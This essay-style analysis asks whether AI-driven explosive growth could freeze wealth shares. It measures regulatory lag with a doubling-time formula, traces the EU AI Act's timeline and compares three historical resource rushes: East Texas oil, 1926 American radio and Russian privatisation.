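Rudolf Laine has argued in an essay that early wealth could last even if nobody's lead grew. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) later included a modified version of the essay in a longer series. Laine notes that rich people and companies have trouble buying talent because they often cannot tell who is good, and the best people may not be for sale. A small group with little capital can therefore still beat a wealthy rival. Once AI can do the work better than people, anyone with enough money can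 run copies of the best AI worker. An investor could fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups without finding any human founders. People without capital would then lose their main way of getting ahead.

Scott Alexander, replying to Laine on his own blog, Astral Codex Ten, restates the argument in terms of returns. If everyone has roughly equally good AI advisers, everyone earns the same return. A person with a thousand times as much capital as a neighbour will still have a thousand times as much after both fortunes have doubled ten times. The years just before returns equalise could increase inequality, for example if shares in AI companies rose far more than everything else.

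Alexander gives eight reasons for doubt, some deliberately far-fetched. AI might kill everyone, or property might lose its meaning. People might have so much that little was left to buy, or move into virtual worlds where they could be as rich as they liked. Large fortunes might shrink as rich people divided them among many children, though he doubts this would matter much, because some would keep their fortunes whole. If people settled other stars, the rich and the poor might live so far apart that they never met.

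A more direct objection to the claim that shares would freeze is that equal returns keep shares constant only if people also save at the same rate. Alexander imagines an early period in which investments grow a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while someone who spends it all has only the next payment. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of this, the largest gap might be between people alive today and those born later.

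He considers taxation quite likely to work. If taxes keep large fortunes growing more slowly than the economy, the fortunes shrink relative to it. For example, if the economy doubled every year and large fortunes grew by only 90% after tax, their size relative to the economy would fall by 5% a year and halve in about 14 years. Voters who oppose a wealth tax now might support one on billionaires who never die and don't work. Laine is more pessimistic. He cites historical research in which large falls in inequality came from war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever from deliberate policy. He also expects states to care less about people whose work they no longer need. The two agree on the arithmetic but disagree mainly about whether governments would choose to redistribute.

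### Which of these arguments need a race

Laine's argument assumes unequal starting wealth, equal returns and saving, and little redistribution. It does not require a race, since an heir who never hurried would keep the same share of wealth as an equally rich founder who did. But believing the argument could start a race, because if shares freeze on some date, everybody has a reason to get rich before then. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander criticises well-off people in Silicon Valley for reasoning this way. He calls the futures in which a few oligarchs take everything a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and plenty for all, and thinks most people would be fine even there. He mostly asserts this, and his reassurance depends partly on the likely winners being generous.

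Davidson's argument about countries assumes only that they differ in size, that growth is superexponential and that copying is slow, so it doesn't depend on a race. The company he describes is racing to build enough before a rival ends its monopoly. The competition for unowned resources is most fully a race, because a claimant who is an hour late can lose everything.

The effect of delaying a law differs in each case. If shares are frozen, a tax passed ten years late still applies to the same people with the same shares, as long as the legislature is still able and willing to pass it. Under Davidson's equation, the gap widens during the delay. In the example above, the larger economy is 2.7 times the size of the smaller at t = 20 and six times at t = 40. In a race for unowned land, a new rule about claims has to take effect before all the land is claimed.

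## How far the economy moves while a law is made

How much land is left when a new rule takes effect depends on how long the rule took. The regulatory lag has six stages:

1. Noticing: officials or the public learn that something has changed.
2. Deciding: a government concludes that the change calls for a rule, and roughly what kind.
3. Drafting and passing: officials write a text, and a legislature amends and adopts it.
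4. Phasing in: the law is in force, but its duties begin on later dates.
5. Enforcing: an authority investigates, orders changes or imposes fines.
6. Litigating: the people who receive those orders and fines challenge them in court.

Governments can stop at any stage of making a law. The legal scholar Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators around the world have answered AI mostly with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, which cannot be enforced.

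Governments can take a long time to notice a change in the economy. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over the carrying while people go on picking and packing. The workers' tasks, hours and pay may all change, but employment statistics show only that they still have jobs. Counts of industrial robots don't help much, because they don't show which tasks the robots took over. Land purchases could be just as hard to interpret. A land registry lists the buyer of each parcel, but if one developer buys through forty subsidiaries, somebody has to link the forty names to see that the buyer is the same.

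People can also disagree about when the lag ends. Liu counts a response as substantive once an institution changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers support. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. By this test, a competition inquiry into land purchases would end the lag on the day it opened, even if the purchases continued. An enforced rule is a better end point for a wealth race, because a review alone doesn't stop anyone from buying. Liu also describes a distributive lag, the delay before support reaches the people who lose out. A land tax would have this lag too, because the treasury has to collect and spend the money before anyone without land is better off.

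### A formula for the gap

Suppose that the lag lasts L years and that economic output doubles every D years. The economy doubles L/D times before anyone enforces the rule, so it grows by the factor

2^(L/D).

We call this factor the gap. At growth of about 3% a year, output doubles in about 24 years, and the gap for a three-year lag is small. The table shows the gap at faster growth rates and how short the lag would have to be to keep the gap at its current size.

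| Doubling time | Gap after a three-year lag | Lag that keeps the gap at 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 1.09 | 3 years |
| 3 years | 2 | 4.5 months |
| 1 year | 8 | 6.5 weeks |
| 3 months | 4,096 | 11 days |

Three years is an eighth of the current 24-year doubling time. For the economy to grow no more than it does now while a law is made, a government would have to finish all six stages in an eighth of the new doubling time, which is six and a half weeks if output doubles every year. Some legislatures have passed emergency laws within days, but passing a law is only part of one stage.

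Only the top of the table has historical precedent. China's economy grew roughly 10% a year for three decades, doubling about every seven years. That gives a gap of about 1.35 over three years. No large economy has sustained a doubling time of three years, let alone one year.

The formula assumes steady growth, but growth would probably accelerate at the start of an AI transition. If output doubles every 24 years for the first half of a three-year lag and every year for the second half, the gap is almost 3. Legislators who judged urgency by the initial growth rate would have expected a gap of 1.09.

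In the bottom row, output doubles twelve times in three years. If energy use kept pace, it would equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after a little over thirteen doublings. Growth that fast would therefore have to slow down soon after the law was made, unless industry moved into space or became far more efficient.

The size of the economy is also only a rough guide to how many claims people have made. Companies that expect a boom may buy before it starts, so they could take a region's last unclaimed site while output still doubles every 24 years. For a particular race, it is better to use the growth rate of the holdings themselves in the formula. If the land that solar developers own doubles every six months, it grows 64-fold during a three-year lag, however slowly the rest of the economy grows.

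### The European AI Act, stage by stage

The European Union's AI Act gives some idea of how long the stages of lawmaking take. It regulates AI products and models and does not allocate land, power or wealth, so it is evidence only about the speed of legislation. A law about ownership could take longer because owners would resist it, or less time because a tax needs fewer technical standards than a safety rule.

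The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note for companies, gives the dates on which its main parts apply:

| Step | Date | Months after the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| First bans apply, for example on social scoring | February 2025 | 45 |
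| Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 |
| The Commission can fine those providers | August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties begin for high-risk uses | December 2027 | 79 |
| Duties begin for AI in regulated products | August 2028 | 87 |

High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The regulated products include medical devices, toys and lifts. *Application of the AI Act*, a page by Belgium's postal and telecoms regulator, BIPT, lists the original dates for the last two steps as August 2026 and August 2027. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by sixteen and twelve months. The new dates still stood on 3 December 2026, when the law firm William Fry repeated them in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

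At today's growth, output would grow by a factor of about 1.2 in the 79 months between the proposal and the start of the duties for high-risk uses. The factor would be 4.6 if output doubled every three years, and 96 if it doubled every year. These figures understate the problem because they leave out the time lawmakers took to notice the issue and decide to act before the proposal.

The change is easier to date for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the Commission's proposal. The proposal had no chapter on such models, and legislators added one before they passed the Act. The duties in that chapter began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and fines became possible after 44. The EU already had a bill in progress, so a parliament that started from nothing in November 2022 would probably have taken longer.

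The Act also shows how lawmakers handle something that grows explosively. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, doubling every five and a half months. At that rate, it would grow more than a hundredfold in the 39 months between the Act's proposal and its entry into force. Yet one of the Act's tests for models that could pose systemic risks is a fixed number, 10^25 operations in training, which more models pass each year. The legislators allowed for this by letting the Commission change the number without a new Act. Fast growth is therefore manageable when an official can update the part of the rule that goes out of date. Land ownership is harder to deal with, because officials usually can't change who owns a site.

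Enforcement has only just begun. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Nearly four months later, the Commission was still gathering information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and how each company had changed its practices. In an open letter, civil society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations, removal from the market and fines would follow, and pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what the companies declare about themselves.

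A company can challenge a fine in court. According to the passage copied in DATUREX's *Recital 169*, the Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act and has unlimited power over the size of fines. Appeals can take years. In a competition case, the Commission fined Google in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the last appeal ended in September 2024. But going to court does not automatically suspend a decision, so a company may have to comply while it litigates.

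### How much of the delay was deliberate

Of the 79 months before the duties for high-risk uses begin, 39 were spent passing the Act and bringing it into force, 24 were a planned phase-in, and 16 come from the postponement. Lawmakers chose the phase-in to give companies and authorities time to prepare. They also voted for the postponement, but in response to other people's delays. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains in its recitals that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise companies and check their products. Lawmakers therefore chose about 30% of the delay outright, or about half if the postponement counts as a choice. The dates alone cannot show how much of the first 39 months was necessary debate.

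The same institutions passed the postponement quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force eight months later, on 27 July 2026. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a law firm note, says it was published at the very last minute, with the original duties due to start on 2 August. Amending a law is easier than writing one, and the deadline probably helped too, since without an agreement companies would have faced duties before the standards explaining them were finished.

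The amending law also sets a much shorter phase-in for its bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Legislators added the bans because such systems had spread since they adopted the original Act. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, a little over four months after the amending law. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission was still taking comments on draft guidelines that day, although breaches could already bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

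These bans are not especially simple. As William Fry explains, the provider of a general image tool may have to show that its safeguards are adequate, which is a matter of judgement. Legislators were willing to let this rule start before the guidance was finished, but they gave the high-risk duties another sixteen months. Those duties cover many more kinds of system, which justifies some of the difference. The rest probably comes from how urgently legislators wanted each rule.

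A phase-in matters more if it exempts whatever already exists. According to Legal 500, if a high-risk system is on the market before the duties for such systems begin, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Companies therefore have some reason to launch early, though most AI products change so often that the exemption may not last long. The same exemption in a land law would do far more damage, because land need never change. Buyers would know the deadline, and whatever they bought before it would stay outside the law.

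If the EU had removed all the deliberate delay after the Act entered into force, the lag would have been 39 months. An economy that doubled every year would still have grown to about 9.5 times its original size by the time the rule applied, rather than 96 times.

Legislators might well also choose shorter phase-ins if they noticed how much more the economy would change during them. Over a two-year phase-in, the economy grows by about 6% at today's speed, but it would quadruple if output doubled every year. The lag in the formula depends partly on the speed of growth, so it is a mistake to treat today's lag as fixed while the doubling time falls.

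### How fast growth might be

If output keeps doubling every 24 years, the gap stays small even for a law as slow as the AI Act. The size of the problem therefore depends on premise 1, the claim that AI and robots bring explosive growth.

The first of two steps in MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of very fast growth concerns research. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the research effort that AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold a year. Since new ideas get harder to find, they calculate that a century of progress in ten years would need roughly a 600-fold increase in total research effort. They round this up to 1,000-fold, then multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which gives 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Even then, once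 AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, a thousand times more than they think necessary.

The second step is from research to output. At present, a factory owner who keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. If robots could do almost all physical work, factories and robots could build more factories and robots without that limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their doubling times of a few years, or even months, on how quickly manufacturers build factories and robots now. They compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person's, and they expect a fairly gradual start because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

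The gap formula depends mostly on the second step, which has less evidence behind it. The figures for research effort extend trends that people have measured for years. Nobody has yet run an industry that reproduces itself, so MacAskill and Moorhouse have to cite living things as proof that fast self-replication is possible.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues ask whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, which would mean that it kept accelerating without any more researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

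- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

Progress is self-sustaining if the product of the three quantities is greater than one. They estimate the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. The second then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

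The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and the company's models gained 16 points on the index over that period. That is a gain of about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and his colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure may be lower still. They also think the figure is rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

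Faster AI progress might not bring faster economic growth. The paper distinguishes the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise output. AI could improve very quickly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and slowly at messier work. Cunningham and his colleagues do expect a general acceleration to cause problems, including institutional inertia, in which regulators, democratic procedures and legal frameworks fall behind.

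Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend the slow view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and spreading those products through the economy as separate steps. The last step takes longest, because organisations and workers have to change how they operate. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories' productivity until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, which took decades. On this view, a very capable AI model could exist for years before the economy's doubling time changed much.

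Recent data fit the slow view. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. If the whole economy gained that much on top of its usual growth, the doubling time would fall from 24 years to about 22, and the gap for a three-year lag would rise from 1.09 to 1.10.

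The robots that premise 1 requires are also rare. Liu reports that the world's factories had 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees in 2024, and that these were mostly conventional machines. Robots that run on general AI models remain largely in research, pilot projects or early sales. Each installation also needs money, a safety certificate, maintenance and changes to the site. Liu still thinks that once firms had dealt with these obstacles, a software update could improve many robots at once.

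The survey shows that explosive growth has not started, but it is weak evidence about whether it ever will, because executives were describing how existing firms used the tools of the past three years. The example of the electric motor also doesn't fit a new company that designs its factory around robots. Such a company has no old production line to replace, so it could grow quickly while established firms adapted slowly. It would still need permits, power and customers, and other people decide how fast it gets those.

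The evidence suggests small gaps for the next few years, but it is a poor guide to what would happen after robots could do most physical work. A forecast alone could start a wealth race, however. If investors wrongly expect explosive growth, they may still end up owning most of the good sites. They would have overpaid, and the sites would earn much less rent than they had hoped, so the effect on the distribution of wealth would also be smaller.

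### The law that already applies

Several legal scholars argue that existing law applies to a new technology even before a legislature writes rules for it. The American judge Frank Easterbrook made a well-known version of this argument in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996). Courts have used the ordinary law of contracts and injuries to decide many cases about people who sold horses or were kicked by them, and lawyers never needed a separate law of the horse. Easterbrook thought that general rules would likewise settle most disputes about the internet. By the same reasoning, if a robot-built solar farm floods a neighbour's field, the neighbour can sue immediately under existing law.

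In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses identifies four legal problems that a new technology may cause. It may need a special rule, make it unclear how an old rule applies, cause an old rule to cover too much or too little, or remove an old rule's original justification. Many technologies cause none of these problems, so it is too crude to call the law late without naming a particular rule and what is wrong with it.

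Her categories are useful for the wealth race. When a company buys pasture from a rancher, the law of sale is clear and applies to this buyer like any other. Anyone who objects has to argue that the country needs a special rule, such as a limit on how much land one company may hold. People disagree about such limits even when nothing is changing quickly, so the absence of one doesn't prove that the law has fallen behind. With resources that nobody owns, however, it may be unclear how the old rules apply at all.

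In *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018), Meg Leta Jones, another legal scholar, criticises the pacing problem's assumption that technology moves by itself and the law follows. Jones argues that laws help to determine which technologies people build. Liu regards governance lag as the main risk from robots but denies that there is a regulatory vacuum, since binding rules already cover machinery and product safety. Liu identifies gaps in regular reporting on where robots work, in responsibility when several companies supply one system, and in timely help for the people affected.

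These replies are convincing about accidents, fraud and faulty products, but less reassuring about wealth. Property and contract law do apply from the first day, but they also give the fastest buyer a secure title. Easterbrook's advice for the internet included creating property rights where there were none, so that people could bargain over them. For unowned resources, that would mean settling ownership early. Unless the state auctioned the rights, as Haddock proposed for the unclaimed farm, the companies best placed to use them would probably get most of them.

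Competition law is the existing branch of law most likely to obstruct a large buyer. Authorities can block some purchases before they happen, but American merger rules generally exempt farmland and undeveloped land from advance notification. An authority could still act against a company that had bought all the usable sites in a region, but it would have to show harm to competition, and a company can become extremely rich without harming competition.

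Some existing taxes may keep up with growth without any new law. If a county taxes land at 1% of its value and the value rises eightfold, the tax bill also rises eightfold, provided officials revalue the land often enough. A fixed fee per acre would shrink to an eighth of its former size relative to an economy that grew eightfold. The fines for general-purpose models contain both kinds of rule, since 3% of turnover grows with the company and €15 million does not. A lag in passing new laws therefore matters less in a country whose existing taxes are proportional, although the rates may be too low for a world in which most income comes from property.

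Critics also argue that much legal delay is a political choice, and the AI Act is partial evidence for this. The reason for a delay does not affect the weak conclusion, since a rule that arrives after the race is late whether legislators were unable or unwilling to act sooner. The reason does affect the remedy, because more staff or AI tools for officials could speed up noticing and drafting but would not persuade legislators who oppose the rule.

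## Three earlier rushes that outran the law

Governments have been slow to regulate rushes for resources before. In East Texas in the early 1930s, oil companies drilled thousands of wells before the state could enforce a limit on pumping. In 1926, American radio stations began using whatever frequencies they liked after a court ruling left nobody in charge of them. In Russia between 1992 and 1996, managers and bankers acquired most of the country's industry while its company law, securities law and commercial courts were still taking shape. Like the AI Act, these cases show how long a law can take, but they also show what people did in the meantime.

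### East Texas oil, 1930 to 1935

On 3 October 1930 a prospector known as "Dad" Joiner struck oil on a farm in Rusk County, Texas. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars*, he had found the largest oil field then known. The field was 43 miles long and five miles wide, and at its peak it produced 37% of US oil.

A Texas landowner could drill for oil or lease the right to a company, but the oil itself belonged to nobody until it came out of a well. Lawyers call this the rule of capture, a form of first possession. Oil under pressure flows towards a well, so a well near a boundary also drains the land next door, and anyone who leaves oil in the ground for later may lose it. Suppose two neighbours above the same pool have one well each. If one of them drills two more, she can expect to get roughly three-quarters of the oil, and the other's only practical remedy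 is to drill as well.

The rush also wasted oil. Gas and water under pressure push oil to the surface, but fast pumping uses up that pressure and leaves pockets of oil trapped in the rock. Libecap and Wiggins (1984), in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*, cite a federal board's estimate that competing firms recovered only 20 to 25% of the oil in a pool, when controlled pumping could have recovered 85 to 90%.

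The East Texas field was shallow, and a well cost only about $26,000, so small firms could join in. By March 1931, 147 firms had wells there. A year after the discovery the field had about 2,200 wells, and by early 1933 it had more than 10,000, so the number doubled about every seven months. By August 1931, during the Depression, the field was producing about 738,000 barrels a day. The price fell as low as two cents a barrel, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, when a barrel cost about 80 cents to produce. Small operators kept pumping anyway, because they had already paid for their wells and a neighbour would get any oil they left in the ground.

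The Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency that regulated oil as well as railways, ordered a limit of 90,000 barrels a day in April 1931, only six months after the discovery. Operators promptly obtained a court injunction against the limit. The agency had one engineer and no geologists, and some of its inspectors took bribes. Its chairman complained that each lawsuit took between six months and two years, during which the operator could run his wells wide open and take his neighbours' oil. That summer a federal court ruled that the agency could act only against physical waste, such as oil lost underground, and could not restrict output to support the price.

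In August about 1,200 producers met and voted unanimously to ask Governor Ross Sterling for martial law. He declared it two days later, and soldiers soon shut down the whole field. When the wells reopened in September, the Railroad Commission allowed each one 225 barrels a day. The price rose from two cents to 85 cents almost overnight, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission. So a government willing to use troops could stop the rush within days, but not lawfully. Sterling had claimed that the oil counties were in a state of insurrection, but in *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a lower court's finding that there had never been a riot or insurrection. The Court also held that the Constitution protected a leaseholder's right to extract oil, subject to reasonable regulation.

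Without the troops, the quotas collapsed. Court injunctions blocked all 19 of the Railroad Commission's quota orders in 1932. That November, the legislature gave the agency power to limit output to market demand, and the price rose from 10 cents back to 85. But many operators pumped more than their quota and smuggled the surplus, known as hot oil, out of the state. In May 1933, the field produced over a million barrels a day and the price fell to four cents, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission.

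A federal ban on shipping hot oil between states followed later in 1933. The Supreme Court struck it down on 7 January 1935, in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, because Congress had given the president too much discretion. Congress replaced the ban 46 days later with the Connally Hot Oil Act. According to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Geologic Survey*, a federal board in the oil town of Kilgore then processed companies' requests to ship oil and helped state agencies find violators.

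The Connally Act passed 52 months after Joiner's discovery. Most of that time went to litigation and failed attempts at enforcement, and very little to noticing the problem. Litigation and enforcement are the last stages of regulatory lag, and they are easy to overlook when measuring how fast legislatures pass bills.

Most of the oil was still in the ground when the rush ended. The field had yielded about 137 million barrels by April 1932 and more than two billion by 1944. A late rule could still protect most of the resource, although lost pressure meant some oil would never come out. The money spent on unnecessary wells was gone for good, which is rent dissipation on a large scale. Libecap and Wiggins cite a congressional committee's figure of 23,000 unnecessary wells, which at $26,000 each comes to about $600 million. Engineers told the committee that 3,000 wells could have drained the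 field.

The quotas themselves caused much of this waste. Because the Railroad Commission set a quota for each well, a firm that drilled a second well doubled its allowance. Firms sank about 110 wells a week for the next year and a half, and to hold total output down the Commission had to keep cutting the allowance, from 225 barrels a well in September 1931 to 37 by December 1932. Special rules let pumping wells produce 40 barrels, so some firms spent $3,500 a well on pumps they didn't need. A quota based on acreage would have removed the incentive to drill. But small firms held 85% of the leases, and many depended on oil that flowed in from their neighbours' land. Seven firms with 94 acres between them were producing 50,000 barrels a day, or over 500 an acre, when the average for the field was ten. Libecap and Wiggins think that regulators had to offer such firms a quota per well to get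 any agreement.

The wells then made better rules harder to adopt. The most efficient arrangement is to run a whole oil pool as one unit and divide the proceeds. Resources' *Oil and the Law of Capture* describes much resistance to this, especially from minor producers, because people had drilled hundreds of thousands of wells expecting that the rules would not change radically.

Libecap and Wiggins do report evidence that regulation made fields last longer. After fifteen years, ten fields discovered before formal regulation were producing 8.6% of their peak output, while ten discovered afterwards were producing 73.9%. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because quotas also lower the peak. The law that ended the rush also created something close to a cartel. State quotas raised the price consumers paid for American oil until the early 1970s and favoured expensive wells over cheap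 ones.

### American radio, 1926 to 1927

A radio frequency is worth little to a station if another one nearby uses it too. In the early 1920s the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, prevented most such clashes by assigning each broadcaster a frequency and operating hours. His authority came from a 1912 law written mainly for ships' wireless telegraphs, and it turned out to be much weaker than he had assumed.

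The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, describes how two rulings took away Hoover's control over radio licences. In 1923 an appeals court held that he had to license anyone who met the statute's requirements. In April 1926 a court in Illinois heard a case against the Zenith Radio Corporation, which had moved its Chicago station to a frequency reserved for Canada. The court held that Hoover could not impose conditions on a licence beyond those in the statute. The Attorney General's office agreed in July, and Hoover stopped assigning frequencies.

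Broadcasters then took the frequencies they wanted. In *United States v. American*, a federal court later described a "scramble for preferred channels" in which many new stations appeared and people began to claim wavelengths as property. There were about 530 stations in July 1926. According to the Supreme Court's account in *NBC v. United States* (1943), almost 200 more went on the air by February 1927, while older ones changed frequency and raised their power as they pleased. Davis (1927), in *The Law of Mass Communication*, counted just under 700 stations on 1 January 1927. Listeners in many places could hear nothing clearly.

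In November 1926 an Illinois judge ordered a newcomer to keep its signal well away from the frequency of the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, partly because the *Tribune* had used it first. If other courts had followed, the earliest broadcasters might have owned the airwaves. On 8 December Congress passed a resolution that limited the length of new licences and made applicants sign away any claim to own a frequency. The *United States Radio Act of 1927* followed on 23 February, ten months after the Zenith decision. It allowed "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof", for limited periods and under federal licence.

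Congress could move this fast because it had a head start. Hoover had been holding national conferences on radio since 1922, and the House of Representatives had passed a radio bill a month before the Zenith decision. Counting from the first conference, the lag was five years. Also, almost nobody wanted the interference to continue, because it annoyed millions of voters every evening and hurt the large broadcasters as much as anyone.

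The Radio Act did not clear the airwaves by itself. *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927* reports that the new Federal Radio Commission started work in March 1927 with no money of its own and before all its members had been confirmed, and that it lost two members within a year. The commission's general reassignment of frequencies took effect only in November 1928, 31 months after the Zenith decision.

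The delay did no physical damage, because interference between two stations on a frequency ends once one of them stops transmitting. But the delay may have affected who controlled broadcasting. Established commercial stations were in the best position to get good licences, and regulators later renewed most licences routinely. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the approach behind the Radio Act helped the big networks consolidate their power through the late 1970s and held back small, independent and noncommercial stations. A licence that the government always renews is quite similar to property, although the government kept the right to change the terms.

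Some critics think Congress intervened too soon. The Voluntaryist's *Chaos In The Air*, an essay hostile to government in general, claims that property rights in frequencies were already developing when federal legislation destroyed them. The economist Ronald Coase made a more careful version of the argument in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). He thought the chaos of 1926 came from the absence of enforceable rights, and that owners could have traded frequencies if the law had defined those rights. The economist Thomas Hazlett argued in 1990 that leading broadcasters and politicians had both preferred licences, which gave the politicians influence over the broadcasters and protected those broadcasters from newcomers.

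If Coase was right, private owners might have used the spectrum more efficiently, especially if the government had auctioned it. But confirming the claims of 1926 would have given the gain to whoever had built a transmitter early. The Radio Act mattered for the distribution of wealth because it withheld permanent title while nobody knew what the frequencies were worth.

### Russian privatisation, 1992 to 1996

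When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the Russian state owned almost all of the country's industry. Many factories made goods that nobody would buy at world prices. But oil and metal companies could sell abroad for dollars while paying their workers in roubles.

Under Russia's 1992 privatisation programme, every citizen could receive a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles and use it to bid for shares in state companies. The government issued nearly 150 million vouchers from October 1992. Before the public could bid, most large firms let their managers and workers buy 51% of the shares, at a price based on old accounts that inflation had made almost meaningless. By the time the voucher auctions ended in mid-1994, over 14,000 medium-sized and large firms had gone through the process. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who worked on the programme, write in *Privatizing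 Russia* (1995) that the auction prices valued all of Russian industry at about as much as one large American company.

The government rushed the sales deliberately because Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, expected that a later parliament or president might try to restore state ownership, and he wanted the sales to be hard to reverse. In the terms of the AI argument, his government was using a rush to produce lock-in.

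After voucher privatization, the state still held large stakes in some of the most valuable companies. In 1995 the government was short of money, and a group of bankers offered to lend it some, with those stakes as security. President Yeltsin approved the loans-for-shares scheme by decree on 31 August, and the auctions took place in November and December. If the government did not repay by September 1996, the lenders could sell the shares. It never repaid, and most of the stakes went to companies connected to the lenders.

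The banks that organised the auctions often won them. Onexim Bank ran the auction for 38% of Norilsk Nickel, the world's largest nickel producer. The stake carried a majority of the votes. The minimum bid was $170 million, and an affiliate of Onexim won with $170.1 million after the organisers disqualified a rival bid of $355 million. Menatep Bank ran the auction for 45% of the oil company Yukos, excluded a competing group of banks, and won with $159 million, $9 million above the minimum. The rejected bid for Norilsk suggests that the treasury gave up at least $185 million on that sale alone.

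Laws that might have restrained the new owners came later. A general company law took effect in January 1996, 39 months after the first vouchers, and a securities law followed in April. The first part of a modern tax code did not take effect until 1999. Courts were slow, inexperienced and often open to influence, so a shareholder with a good case had little chance of enforcing a judgment.

The legal scholars Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova had advised the Russian government on company law. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), they argue that this order of events did great harm. An owner who controlled a company but held only part of its shares could gain more by looting it than by running it well. Suppose he controls an oil company and owns half of its shares, and has it sell oil worth $100 to his own trading firm for $60. He gains $40 through the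 trading firm and loses only $20 as a shareholder. Black, Kraakman and Tarassova estimate that the controlling owners of Yukos skimmed over 30 cents of each dollar of revenue in 1996, while the company fell behind on wages and taxes and failed to invest in its oil fields.

Shleifer and the political scientist Daniel Treisman give a much more favourable account in *A Normal Country* (2004). They point out that Yukos, Norilsk Nickel and the oil company Sibneft became far more profitable after the auctions. From about 1999, Yukos and Sibneft also raised output faster than oil companies that the state still controlled. In *Loans for Shares Revisited* (2010), Treisman adds that the scheme covered only a dozen companies, and that several of the stakes went to the firms' existing managers instead of outside bankers.

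Both accounts can be right about different years. Owners had reason to loot while they feared they might soon lose their companies, and more reason to invest once their control looked secure. The profit figures are hard to interpret because the rouble lost about two-thirds of its value in 1998 and the oil price then more than doubled, which would have enriched any Russian exporter. The comparison with state-controlled oil companies partly corrects for this, but the bankers had probably picked some of the most promising firms.

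In *The Productivity Effects of Privatization* (2006), David Brown, John Earle and Álmos Telegdy tracked thousands of ordinary manufacturers and estimated that private domestic owners raised productivity by about 15% in Romania and 8% in Hungary but lowered it by about 3% in Russia. Firms with foreign owners did much better in every country studied. So the average Russian privatization seems to have done little for productivity, whatever happened at a few large exporters.

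None of this shows whether the sales were fair, because a company can flourish under an owner who paid far too little for it. By the early 2000s, about two dozen business groups controlled a large part of Russian industry. Most Russians regarded their ownership as illegitimate, which made it politically easy for the state to seize Yukos later.

### Slow law, bad law or captured government

| | East Texas oil | American radio | Russian industry |
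|---|---|---|---|
| Rule at the start | Oil belongs to whoever pumps it | Anyone qualified gets a licence and picks a frequency | Insiders, voucher holders and favoured banks buy state firms |
| Fastest part of the rush | 1931 to mid-1933 | July 1926 to February 1927 | October 1992 to June 1994, and late 1995 |
| Main law that followed | Connally Act, after 52 months | Radio Act, after 10 months | Company law, after 39 months |
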